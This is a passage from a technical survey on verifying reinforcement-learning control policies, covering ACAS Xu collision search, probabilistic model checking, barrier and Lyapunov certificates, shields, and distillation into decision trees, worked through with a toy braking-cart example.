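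A cart moving at 2 m/s with less than 3 m of room is certain to crash. A cart could coast into that range only from less than 5 m, where the policy always brakes. The search finds no further dangerous states at 2 m/s, and none at 1 m/s beyond the last metre. A cart that starts at 2 m/s with at least 3 m of room will therefore never crash, however long the run.

Searching backwards from the unsafe set is useful when that set is much smaller than the start set. The search follows only states that lead to a failure, and it can stop once no earlier states remain to examine.

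### Collisions in an aircraft system

ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid colliding with another aircraft. Its designers worked out the best advice for each situation by *dynamic programming*, which solves a decision problem backwards from its final outcomes, and stored the results in a large table. Researchers later replaced the table with 45 small neural networks fitted to it, which reduced its size by a factor of about 1,000. Bak and Tran (2022) tested these networks in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* by searching backwards from every possible collision between the unmanned aircraft and an intruding one.

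The networks are therefore not a product of reinforcement learning, and they belong to an early prototype. But they pose the same problem as a learned policy, because each piece of advice changes the situation in which the next is given. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons. Once a second, the system selects a network based on its previous advice and the time left before the aircraft lose their vertical separation. The network then recommends no turn, or a turn to the left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.

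Most earlier proofs about these networks cover only single decisions, such as turning when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

Bak and Tran assumed favourable conditions: perfect sensors, advice that takes effect immediately, constant speeds, and an intruder that flies straight. Noisy measurements or slow pilots therefore couldn't explain any collision they found. Every run had to start with the aircraft more than 60,760 ft (10 nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active. A run counted as unsafe if the aircraft came within 500 ft horizontally with no vertical separation, known in aviation as a near mid-air collision.

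#### Rounding the state

Bak and Tran used *state quantisation* instead of calculating bounds on the networks' outputs. They divided the possible positions, headings and speeds into a grid and replaced each state with a representative point of its cell before running the network. Every state in a cell then receives the same advice, which can be found by running the network once. The difficulty of the analysis therefore depends far more on the number of cells than on the size or type of network.

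For their first attempt, they used steps of 500 ft for position, 100 ft/s for speed and 1.5 degrees for heading. Only the aircraft's relative position matters, so they could place the intruder at the centre of the map, flying east, at the moment of collision. They then divided the collision states into partitions:

| Quantity | Number of parts |
|---|---|
| Position of the unmanned aircraft | 4 |
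| Its speed, 100–1,200 ft/s | 11 |
| Intruder's speed, 0–1,200 ft/s | 12 |
| Heading of the unmanned aircraft | 240 |
| Previous advice | 5 |
| Vertical separation: constant or shrinking | 2 |
| All combinations | 1,267,200 |

For each partition, the search works like this:

1. Reverse the aircraft's motion by one second, assuming a particular piece of advice. With a fixed turn rate the motion is linear, so this gives the exact set of earlier states.
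2. List the grid cells that overlap this earlier set.
3. Run the appropriate network on each cell, and keep the cells where it gives the advice assumed in step 1.
4. Repeat from the parts of the earlier set that lie in those cells. If one of the cells is more than 60,760 ft from the intruder, the search has found a run from a permitted start to a collision. If no cells remain, no run leads to this partition.

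A collision found this way occurs in the rounded system and might not happen in the original, so Bak and Tran replayed each one without rounding. If the collision disappeared, they could halve the grid steps and search again.

#### What the search found

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and when Bak and Tran replayed the run on the original system, it collided too. In one case, a slow aircraft began turning as soon as the intruder came into range but still could not get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this.

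In another, more worrying case, the unmanned aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into danger. Evaluators often simulate many encounters and count the collisions with and without such a system. A good overall result can hide cases like this one, where the system itself causes the collision.

A third collision may have come from how the inputs represent angles. A few seconds before impact, the direction to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction, but the network received very different numbers, and its advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn.

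Random simulation was much less effective at finding such cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations each in level flight and 100 more with changing altitude. The level-flight batches averaged 17.07 unsafe runs, or about one in 88,000 simulations. With changing altitude the average was 0.07, so at least 93 of the 100 batches contained no unsafe runs.

The simulations also made high speeds look safer than they were. In 150 million runs in level flight, no collision involved an unmanned aircraft flying faster than 452.3 ft/s. The backward search found a collision in level flight at 881.6 ft/s, and another at 964.1 ft/s with changing altitude. These results do not measure how often the prototype would fail in service, which depends on how often aircraft meet in such conditions.

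Many of the collisions involved a slow unmanned aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried to prove safety with the unmanned aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. They reduced the grid steps to 250 ft and 50 ft/s. The search examined 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors, and found no route to a collision. When they lowered the speed range to 950 to 1,000 ft/s, the proof failed and they found the collision at 964.1 ft/s.

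#### What the proof covers

The proof for 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s applies to the rounded system. It does not show that the original system is safe, because the original can give different advice within a single cell.

Rounding can remove a failure. Suppose the cart rounds its distance down to a multiple of 5 m before choosing an action. At 8 m and 3 m/s, the policy then receives a distance of 5 m and brakes. In the run from 11 m, the cart with rounding stops 2 m from the wall, and it stops safely from every state in which it has enough room to stop. A proof that it does so would be correct but would not cover the original cart, which still crashes from 11 m.

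A developer can make such a proof useful by including the rounding in the deployed system. Bak and Tran suggest that this could suit certification, since the system would then behave like a large lookup table. They expect the rounding to reduce performance slightly in most cases.

They also prove that repeatedly refining the grid will eventually yield either a safety proof for the rounded system or a collision in the original system. This is weaker than ordinary completeness, because the two possible outcomes concern different systems.

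Another limit is that Bak and Tran checked for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft meeting head-on at 1,200 ft/s each would cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. Enlarging the sets to cover the motion between checks would fix this, but the proof does not include that step.

The backward search is nevertheless fast. For one fixed pair of speeds, it proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe in 60.6 seconds, which is at most about two processor-hours on the server used. An earlier forward analysis of a simpler system, Horizontal CAS, took 227 processor-hours for the same speeds, but its task was harder because it covered the networks without rounding.

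### Random faults and random policies

So far, each state and action has led to a single next state. Real brakes sometimes fail, and then the useful question is how likely a crash is. *Probabilistic model checking* calculates such probabilities from a model of the whole system. Bacci and Parker, in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to policies whose actions may fail or happen twice. The probability F of reaching a failure state from state s within k steps is

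F(s, k) = 1 if s is a failure state

F(s, 0) = 0 for every other state

F(s, k) = Σ P(s → s′) · F(s′, k − 1) otherwise

where P(s → s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states.

Suppose each of the cart's attempts to brake has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others. If the cart starts from 5 m at 2 m/s, the probability of a crash is 1% within three seconds and 1.99% within five, after which it stops rising. A certificate with a three-second horizon would be correct, but it would cover only about half the risk.

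This calculation covers one start state. To cover a whole region, Bacci and Parker group the states into boxes and divide each box according to the action the policy takes. The system could be in any part of a box, so they assume the worst part each time, which gives an upper bound on the failure probability. If the cart starts between 5 and 6 m at 2 m/s, the bound is 19%. Dividing the range at 5.5 m shows that carts in the nearer part brake immediately and crash about 2% of the time. The 19% comes from carts in the farther part, which coast first and have less room for a second attempt.

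Bacci and Parker tested their tool, MOSAIC, on policies for balancing a pole and swinging up a pendulum. The tool can identify the start regions where the failure probability stays below a chosen limit.

A policy can be random too. It might brake with a probability of 60% in one state and 70% in a neighbouring one. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Bacci and Parker extended their approach to such policies by storing a range of probabilities for each box and using the worst values in the range. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) presents a method that has no time limit and gets the probabilities by querying the trained policy. It checks one policy in an environment already modelled as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions and transition probabilities.

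### Training on boxes of states

Much of the difficulty comes from finding out what the network does across a box. In *Trainify*, Jin, Tian and colleagues remove this difficulty during training by dividing the state space into boxes and giving the network the limits of the current box instead of the exact state. The policy then takes the same action everywhere in the box, much like the cart with rounded distances.

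After training, their tool calculates where each box leads and draws an arrow to every box that overlaps the result. The resulting graph is finite, so a standard model checker can test rules for whole runs, including rules that require the system to reach a goal. If a rule fails, the tool splits the boxes responsible and resumes training.

Some failures in the graph are false alarms. For example, the cart that rounds down to multiples of 5 m coasts from the 10–15 m box at 3 m/s to 7–12 m, which overlaps the 5–10 m box. Braking from that box leads to 2–7 m at 2 m/s, which overlaps the 0–5 m box, where some carts crash. The graph therefore contains a path from 10–15 m to a crash, although no real run follows it. Jin and colleagues split such boxes without checking whether the failure is real, which adds rounds of training.

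They eventually proved every rule they had set on six control tasks. Verisig 2.0, another verifier, proved only 8 of the 16 corresponding cases for ordinary policies. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because Verisig did not support the rule in six of the other eight cases. But simulations revealed violations in three of the unproved cases and none in the policies trained on boxes.

The approach also scales well to larger networks. On a task in which a car must reach a hilltop, enlarging the network's layers from 16 to 200 neurons raised the verification time from 27 to 29 seconds. For the ordinary policies, Verisig's time rose from 46 seconds to more than an hour. The approach's main drawback is that it cannot certify an existing policy, because developers must train the policy this way from the beginning.

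Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training*, apply the same idea to random policies. Because each box has a single set of action probabilities, they can read these directly from the network. They also keep the model smaller by reusing boxes as they build it. They report tighter limits on the probability of unsafe behaviour, over longer horizons, than the best previous method.

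### When the model is wrong

All these results depend on a model of the environment, and in ARCH-COMP, changing the model reversed a verdict. One benchmark has a network that adjusts the torque on a pendulum every 0.05 seconds. The rule requires the pendulum to stay within certain angles from half a second to one second after the start, and CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that it does. The fourth tool, immrax, cannot represent the pauses between adjustments, so it assumes that the network adjusts the torque continuously. Under that assumption, the pendulum breaks the rule even though the network and the equations of motion are the same, and a simulation confirms the violation.

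Assumptions about people can matter just as much. Another benchmark, VerticalCAS, advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. For an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 ft/s, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the advice safe if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, but both found a violation if the pilot always chooses the worst one. A certifier can vary assumptions like these to see which ones change the verdict.

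Probabilities need the same scrutiny. If the cart's brakes fail 20% of the time instead of 10%, the risk of a crash from 5 m at 2 m/s rises from about 2% to nearly 8%. The assumption that failures are independent also matters. Suppose the floor is wet in 10% of runs and the brakes fail throughout those runs. Each attempt to brake still fails 10% of the time on average, but the crash risk rises from about 2% to 10%.

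One precaution against a mismatch between the model and reality is to include a range of behaviour in the model. In ARCH-COMP's unicycle benchmark, for example, the vehicle's acceleration may differ from its expected value by up to 0.0001, and a proof has to cover every value in that range. A wider range makes the proof more credible but harder to complete, because the calculated sets grow faster. Marzari and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem, including whether a guarantee should cover one environment or a set of them.

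Recorded runs can reveal a mismatch between the model and the real system. Each recorded next state should lie within the set that the model predicts, and a single one outside it shows that the model is wrong. For example, if the cart brakes at 5 m and 2 m/s, the dry-floor model predicts 3 m and 1 m/s a second later. On the wet floor, where only every second braking attempt works, the log would show 3 m and still 2 m/s. By then the crash is three seconds away, and even perfect brakes would need all the remaining distance to stop the cart.

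A certifier can use logs to test the model only in states that the system has visited. The cart's training runs contain no transitions at 3 m/s, so they cannot show whether the brakes work as well at that speed. A proof about unseen states may rest on a model that nobody has tested in those states. To rely on the proof, the certifier needs separate evidence about the dynamics, such as brake measurements at 3 m/s.

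## Safety certificates for unlimited time, and overriding the policy

A forward reachability proof covers only the steps that the verifier has computed. To cover all later steps, engineers look for an *invariant set*, a set of safe states that the policy never leaves once inside. Song, Wang and Yang (2026) explain in *Toward AI Trustworthiness* that a regulator would want one because every run that starts in the set stays safe forever.

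The usual way to describe such a set is with a function that gives each state a number. The verifier then has to check only how that number changes over one step, instead of following whole runs.

### Barrier functions

A *barrier function* B separates safe states from unsafe ones. If s′ is the state one step after s under the policy, the conditions are:

1. B(s) ≥ 0 for every start state.
2. B(s) < 0 for every unsafe state.
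3. If B(s) ≥ 0, then B(s′) ≥ 0.

A run starts with B at 0 or more, and B stays at 0 or more after every step because of the third condition. The second condition then guarantees that the run never reaches an unsafe state.

For the cart, a natural choice is the distance to the wall minus the distance needed to stop:

B = d − v(v + 1)/2

If the cart brakes, both distances shrink by v, so B stays the same. If it coasts, only the distance to the wall shrinks, so B falls by v. The third condition therefore allows the cart to coast only when B is at least v.

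| Speed | Policy coasts from | B at that distance | B lost by coasting | Third condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 3.5 m | 2.5 | 1 | holds |
| 2 m/s | 5.5 m | 2.5 | 2 | holds |
| 3 m/s | 7.5 m | 1.5 | 3 | fails from 7.5 m up to 9 m |

At 1 and 2 m/s, the cart never leaves the set where B is at least 0, so a cart that starts with enough room to stop never crashes. At 3 m/s, the condition fails in exactly those states where the cart still has room to stop but coasts into a state where it doesn't. In the run from 11 m, B goes from 5 to 2 to −1. It then stays at −1 because braking cannot raise it, and the cart ends 1 m past the wall.

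Some runs from the set may still be safe when a condition fails. For example, the cart stops in time from 10 m at 3 m/s. Another function might certify a smaller set that includes this run, so failing to find a barrier function is not evidence that a policy is dangerous.

### Lyapunov functions

A barrier function cannot show that a policy achieves anything. For that, engineers use a *Lyapunov function* V, which works like a measure of energy that drains away as the system approaches its goal x*. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, use these conditions:

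- V(x*) = 0
- V(x) > 0 in every other state
- V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x), where x′ is the next state and κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1

With κ at 0.1, V at least halves every seven steps. Only the goal has V = 0, so the system must approach the goal as V shrinks towards 0. The states where V is below some level ρ also form an invariant set, because V never rises. This requires the next state to always stay within the region where the conditions hold.

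The same idea works for the cart, although it has many resting places instead of one goal. Let V be the distance d while the cart is moving and 0 once it has stopped. A moving cart covers at least 1 m every second, so V falls by at least 1 each second. A cart moving at 1 or 2 m/s with enough room therefore stops within d seconds, and the barrier function shows that it doesn't crash.

Numerical verifiers struggle to confirm that V decreases close to the goal, because it changes so little there. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) therefore leaves a small neighbourhood of the goal out of the verification. Such a proof can show that the system comes close to the goal and stays near it, but not that it converges to the goal exactly.

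### Random outcomes

When outcomes are random, the aim is usually to reach a target and avoid unsafe states with at least some probability p. A *reach-avoid supermartingale* is a function V that proves this. It must satisfy four conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every start state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- In every state outside the target where V is below 1/(1 − p), the average of V one step later is lower by at least a fixed amount ε.

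The cart in the earlier example starts from 5 m at 2 m/s, with brakes that fail on 10% of attempts. Proving that it stops safely with a probability of at least 95% requires V to be at least 20 in unsafe states, which here include states from which a crash is certain.

| State | V now | Average V a second later |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m, 2 m/s | 1 | 0.59 |
| 3 m, 2 m/s | 5 | 4.7 |
| 3 m, 1 m/s | 0.1 | 0.04 |
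| 2 m, 1 m/s | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 1 m, 1 m/s | 3 | 2 |
| Crash certain | 20 | – |
| Stopped safely | 0 | – |

V starts at 1, and its average never rises. If more than one run in 20 reached a value of 20, the average would exceed 1, so the risk of a crash is at most 5%. The average also falls by at least 0.04 a second and can't go below 0, so the cart cannot keep rolling forever. The true risk is 1.99%. A better choice of V would give a bound closer to that, but this one already proves the 5% bound with no time limit.

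Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, cite work from 2023 in which Žikelić and colleagues trained policies with reach-avoid guarantees for systems with continuous actions. Their own method is for discrete actions and states made up of whole numbers, and it does not need a function V. It also allows outcomes with unknown probabilities, for which it assumes the worst case. It works like this:

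1. Group the states by simple conditions. At first the only condition is whether a state is unsafe.
2. Work out which groups the policy's actions can lead to, and with what probabilities.
3. Calculate the highest probability of ever reaching an unsafe group. As with Bacci and Parker's boxes of states, this gives an upper bound. If the bound is within the permitted limit, the policy is safe.
4. Otherwise, check whether real runs reach unsafe states that often. If they do, the policy is unsafe. If the check cannot confirm this, add conditions that split the groups and start again.

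There are finitely many states, so the process always ends given enough time and memory. Vinzent and colleagues allowed 12 hours and 4 GB of memory for each of 32 test cases. The tasks were stacking blocks, solving sliding puzzles and delivering packages, and the policies had two hidden layers of 16 to 64 neurons. The method finished 16 cases, while general-purpose probabilistic model checkers finished only one. For one 64-neuron policy with four blocks, the method put the worst-case probability of failure between 17% and 19% after about two hours.

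The worst-case probability of failure was at least 95% in ten of the 16 finished cases, and at least 17% in all of them. In ten of the unfinished cases, the method had established only that this probability was between 10% and 100%. These experiments show that the method can expose bad policies, but none proved that a policy rarely fails.

### Learning the function

A suitable B for the cart is easy to guess. For a drone it is not, so researchers often train a neural network to serve as the function. Training can enforce the conditions only at sampled states, and a verifier has to cover the rest. The two work in a loop:

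1. Train a candidate function on sampled states.
2. Search for a state that breaks one of the conditions.
3. Add any such counterexample to the training data and train again.
4. When the search finds no more, run a sound verifier. If it returns a counterexample, go back to step 3.

The proof does not depend on where the candidate function came from. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), for example, language models propose the candidates, and an SMT solver or the proof checker Lean verifies them.

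Yang and colleagues trained the policy and V together, using a fast gradient-based search for counterexamples, and ran the slow verifier, α,β-CROWN, only after training. They also gave the verifier a weaker condition to prove. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout a box of states, then certified the largest set {V < c} that fitted inside. The new condition requires V to fall, and the next state to stay in the box, only at states in the box where V is below a threshold ρ. Suppose the box is a square, the system moves 10% closer to its centre at each step, and V is the squared distance from the centre. The earlier methods certify only the largest circle inside the square, about 79% of its area, while the new condition certifies the whole square.

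Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, made verification part of training. Their method divides the box into smaller boxes, calculates a bound on how badly the conditions could fail in each, and adjusts the networks to reduce that bound. It keeps splitting the boxes that remain unproved, then passes all the boxes to the verifier as a starting point. The table compares the two methods, with percentages giving the volume of the certified region as a share of the box Shi and colleagues used.

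| System | State variables | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 33 s, 42% | 1.8 s, 88% |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 1.1 hours, 0.06% | 49 s, 1% |
| Quadrotor that relies on distance sensors | 8 | 8.9 hours, 0.0007% | 0.8 hours, 0.1% |

The improvement is large, but the certified share of the box still drops sharply as state variables are added. For the last system, Shi and colleagues certified a region 164 times larger than before, but that region is only about a thousandth of the box, and the verifier had to examine about 2.7 billion boxes to certify it. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) also reports that the computation needed for this kind of verification grows rapidly with the number of state variables, and calls this an open problem.

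#### Policies that already exist

Both methods train the policy to make the proof easier, but a certifier usually receives a finished policy and has to find a function V that certifies it. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) does this with a ReLU network for V. The network divides the state space into regions where V is linear, so the method lists the regions and checks each one separately. The times below include both learning and verifying V.

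| System | State variables | Policy network | Network for V | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 2 layers of 6 neurons | 2 layers of 8 | 11 s |
| Two-jointed robot arm | 4 | 4 layers of 64 | 3 layers of 14 | 53 min |
| Spread of an epidemic | 10 | none | 3 layers of 8 | 77 s |

The robot arm is a better guide to what the method can do for a certifier than the ten-variable system, which has no policy to verify. Once V was ready for the arm, checking it took 143 seconds, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, the two best tools in the 2026 verification competition, each failed to finish within an hour.

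Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking such a function is co-NP-complete, so no method is likely to be fast in every case. They also check that V decreases throughout a box, but a state near the edge may still leave the box while V is decreasing. Without a separate proof that no state leaves, the guarantee covers only a set {V < c} that fits inside the box.

Song and colleagues also start from a finished policy, but look for an invariant set directly. A box is the easiest kind to verify, because it only requires calculating bounds on the next state and checking that they lie within the box. The cart has no useful invariant box in terms of distance and speed, because the distance it needs depends on its speed. It does have one in terms of B and speed, for instance B from 0 to 10 and speeds up to 2 m/s. Song and colleagues train an invertible network to find such coordinates, then use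 α,β-CROWN to prove that the box is invariant. They found invariant sets for all 45 of their test systems. The method they compared against found none, but they had adapted it from a method for a different problem.

#### Checking what the proof covers

With a learned function, the certifier has a second network to check, and mistakes in the checking can be subtle. Yang and colleagues found that the code behind an earlier proof for a vertical take-off drone had skipped parts of the region it was supposed to cover. Shi and colleagues report that the earlier training method no longer worked once the error was fixed. A certificate should therefore list the verified boxes so that others can confirm they cover the whole region.

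The equations of motion used in a proof can also differ from those of the real system. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark on quadrotor stability in which a small ReLU network approximates the quadrotor's physics, so a proof on that benchmark applies only to the approximation.

### Where the proof fails

When the third condition fails, as it does for the cart at 3 m/s, an engineer can restrict the operating region, retrain the policy or override some of its actions.

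Restricting the region is simplest. The proof covers 1 and 2 m/s, so a device that keeps the cart from reaching 3 m/s would be enough, though the certificate would then depend on that device.

Retraining could start some runs at 3 m/s, but the new policy would need a new proof and may behave differently in states where the old one worked. Suppose retraining raised the cart's braking threshold by 1.5 m at every speed. This would fix the fault at 3 m/s, but a cart that starts 6 m from the wall at 2 m/s would stop 3 m away instead of 1 m.

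An override corrects individual actions without changing the policy. In the cart example, the override brakes whenever the cart is moving at 3 m/s and is less than 9 m from the wall. This changes the policy's decision only from 7.5 m up to 9 m. A cart that starts 11 m from the wall at 3 m/s now begins braking at 8 m and stops 2 m from the wall. With the override, the barrier conditions hold at all three speeds, so the cart never crashes from any state where it has room to stop.

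An override that only prevented crashes in the next second would act too late. The last chance to save the run that starts at 11 m comes at 8 m, three seconds before the cart would hit the wall if it kept coasting. The override therefore has to keep the cart inside an invariant set, and the barrier function shows when to act.

### Shields and what they cost

A *shield* is a program that checks each action before the agent takes it and replaces any that would break a given rule. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) measured the overhead of shielding in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained more than 250 agents on Particle World, in which an agent moves to a target while avoiding obstacles, and selected the best five. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but a verifier found unsafe decisions in all five agents.

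In further runs, these agents had collision rates of 0.21% to 0.62% without a shield and 0% with one. The shield replaced between 5% and 11% of their actions. Checking every action multiplied the computing time by 31 to 40.

Corsi and colleagues reduced this overhead by running the shield only where the policy might need it. A sampling method first divides the input space into regions that look safe or unsafe. A sound verifier then checks the regions that look safe, and any that fail are added to the unsafe ones. The system merges the unsafe regions into a shorter list and runs the shield only inside them. Verification took about two hours per agent but is needed only once.

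With this method, the shield was active 29% to 45% of the time, and computing time was 13 to 22 times that of the unshielded agent. On a robot navigation task, this multiple fell from 4.4–4.8 to 1.5–3.6. However, the researchers skipped sound verification on that task, so the guarantee there is only probabilistic.

These multiples depend heavily on the rules. Corsi and colleagues gave each shield 1,000 formulas to check, whereas the cart's override only compares two numbers. A shield also needs a model of how the environment responds, and the safe action it chooses may not be the best one for the task.

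### Barrier filters

When actions are continuous, an override can change them by just enough to make them safe. A *control barrier filter* picks the action closest to the policy's choice that satisfies

B(s′) ≥ ρ·B(s)

where ρ is a number from 0 to 1, unrelated to the ρ used with Lyapunov functions. At 0, this is the ordinary barrier condition. A higher value makes the system approach the boundary more gradually.

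Starting 12 m from the wall at 3 m/s, the cart with the basic override stops exactly at the wall. With ρ at 0.5, it stops 2 m short and still takes five seconds to stop. But the filter also overrides the policy when the cart is moving at 2 m/s and is from 5.5 m up to 7 m from the wall, where the policy was already safe.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, used filters to train simulated robots that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Suppose a robot is 1 m from an obstacle, and the filter limits its approach speed to half the remaining distance per second. If the policy chooses to approach at 2 m/s while moving sideways at 1 m/s, the filter cuts the approach to 0.5 m/s and leaves the sideways motion alone. The researchers also tried an additional reward that penalised the policy for choosing actions that the filter would change. They tested each version in 1,000 random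 environments:

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with only the filter did very well while the filter was running, but did worse than the ordinary policy once the filter was removed, apparently because it had learned to rely on the corrections. Adding the reward largely prevented this. The difference between 92.7% and 91.9% could easily be chance, so it is unclear whether the filter itself helped the unaided policy. The gap was wider, at 91.7% to 87.6%, when random disturbances affected the robots' motion.

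A humanoid robot trained with both methods avoided obstacles and climbed 30 cm stairs without a filter, while one trained without them stumbled on the same stairs. The researchers conclude that the policy had learned to act safely without the filter. The tests partly support this, but the simulated robots failed about 7% of the time without the filter and 1% with it. There is also no proof that an unfiltered policy is safe, however it was trained.

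### Whether the guarantee belongs to the policy

One objection to overrides is that the resulting guarantee does not show that the network's policy is safe by itself. This is correct, because even a cart that chose its actions at random would never crash if an override made it brake whenever coasting would bring B below 0.

People near the cart are at risk from the whole machine, and the policy and the override together are another policy. A proof for the combination is as good as any other, and often easier to obtain because the override is a short rule. Marzari and colleagues list as an open question whether guarantees should apply to the policy or to the closed loop. The closed loop matters more when deciding whether to put a particular machine into service.

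The objection still matters in practice because the certificate must name the combination of policy and override, and it no longer applies if someone removes the override or moves the policy to another machine. The override can also fail. For example, a shield that multiplies computing time by 30 might miss a deadline, and the 38.7% success rate shows how badly a policy can do without its protection.

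Verification-guided shielding limits this dependence, because a sound verifier has checked the policy's own decisions wherever the shield is off. Elsewhere, a certifier can check how often the override acts and how the policy performs without it. At 3 m/s, the cart's override acts in half of the runs that start far away, and each of those runs would otherwise crash. A certificate that reported only zero crashes would not show how much the cart depends on the override.

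## Replacing the network with a decision tree or program

With an override, the network still chooses the action most of the time. A more drastic option is *policy distillation*, which means training a simpler policy to copy the network. The copy is often a *decision tree*, which picks an action by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the state.

Suppose the cart's training runs use only whole metres, start well away from the wall and end when the cart stops. In these runs, the network brakes at 3 m but not at 4 m when the speed is 1 m/s, and at 5 m but not at 6 m when it is 2 m/s. Standard tree-fitting software puts each dividing line halfway between the nearest examples, which gives this tree:

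```
if speed > 1.5 m/s:
    brake if distance < 5.5 m, otherwise coast
otherwise:
    brake if distance < 3.5 m, otherwise coast
```

The tree has seven *nodes*, of which three are questions and four are *leaves* that give an action. Each leaf covers a box of states and gives the same action for all of them. A verifier therefore checks one case per leaf, while the number of cases for a network can double with every ReLU. For example, the rule that the cart must brake at 1 to 3 m and 2 to 3 m/s concerns only one leaf, whose action is to brake.

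### How VIPER copies a policy

A network can be copied by recording its runs and fitting a tree to the record, but this often fails because the tree's mistakes lead to states that the record doesn't contain. For example, the cart's network always brakes at 5 m and 2 m/s, so its runs never reach 3 m at that speed. A tree that coasts at 5 m by mistake will reach 3 m at 2 m/s and must then brake at once to avoid a crash, but the record contains no example of braking in that state.

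An earlier method called DAgger solves this problem by running the copy and asking the original what it would do in each state the copy reaches. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which also takes into account how much each mistake would cost:

1. Run the current tree several times. In the first round there is no tree yet, so run the network.
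2. Label every visited state with the action the network would take there.
3. Add these states to the ones from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training sample from the whole collection, favouring states where a wrong action would be costly.
5. Fit a new tree to the sample, then go back to step 1.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends the method to several agents that act together.

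The weight of a state in step 4 is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the return the network would earn from state s, and the minimum is the return after the worst possible first action. Suppose the cart's return is −1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. At 11 m and 2 m/s the cart is safe whichever action comes first, so the weight is 0. At 4 m and 2 m/s, coasting makes a crash certain, so the weight is 1. The tree can then spend its few questions on the states where the choice matters. If a network has no Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithms of its action probabilities instead.

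Bastani and colleagues use an agent on a row of squares to show why counting mistakes is not enough. To win the largest prize, the agent must walk left and step down just before the end of the row. A prize almost as large lies at the right-hand end. A policy that always goes left disagrees with the expert on only one square but earns nothing, while one that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly the full prize.

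The weights also made the trees smaller. On Atari Pong, perfect play took 769 nodes with VIPER and 7,967 with DAgger.

### Proofs about the trees

Bastani and colleagues checked four trees, each of which had earned the maximum reward in ordinary play:

| Task | Tree size | Property | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | how far a state can change before the action does | under 2.9 s for each of 5 states |
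| Simplified Pong | 31 nodes | never misses the ball | under 5 s |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 nodes | the pole stays up for 10 steps | 1.5 s |
| Cart-pole, balancing | 3 nodes, with a formula in each leaf | the system returns to upright after a small disturbance | 3.9 s |

The Atari result is the weakest, since it covers single decisions around five states, but it does show the difference in speed. On a neural network trained for the task, Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and did not finish the fifth within an hour. Network verifiers have improved a great deal since 2018, so the gap is probably smaller now.

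In simplified Pong, a wall replaces the opponent. The researchers tried to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. Because the same argument applies again after each return, the proof would cover unlimited time. The solver instead found a counterexample near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The researchers added one question at the top of the tree to correct its action in those states, and the solver then proved that the tree never loses. Making the paddle slightly longer also worked.

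The original network did not have this fault. Copying had introduced it, although the network and the tree had both played perfectly in tests.

The cart-pole proofs depend on approximations of the physics. For the balancing result, the researchers copied a conventional controller instead of a learned policy, because neither the trained network nor the tree copied from it was stable in the required sense.

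### Which policy the proof covers

A proof about the tree applies to the deployed system if the tree itself is deployed, under the usual assumptions about the environment. If the network is deployed and the tree is used only for analysis, the proof applies to the network only in states where the two are known to choose the same action. Researchers usually report *fidelity*, the share of states on which the tree and the network agree, but they measure it on states that occurred in runs.

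The cart's tree has a fidelity of 100% on the training states and agrees with the network at every distance at 1 and 2 m/s. At 3 m/s, the network brakes below 7.5 m, but the tree brakes only below 5.5 m. Starting from 10 m, the network coasts to 7 m, brakes and stops 1 m from the wall. The tree coasts to 4 m and crashes. At 3 m/s, the tree crashes from every distance because it brakes only when the cart has less than the 6 m it needs to stop. Yet the two policies agree at 19 of the 21 whole-metre distances from 0 to 20 m at this speed.

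A copy can also be safer than the original. Suppose an engineer builds the cart's override into the tree, so that the tree brakes at distances below 9 m when the cart is moving at 3 m/s. The new tree is provably safe from every state with enough room to stop, and its fidelity on the training states remains 100%, but the network still crashes from 11 m.

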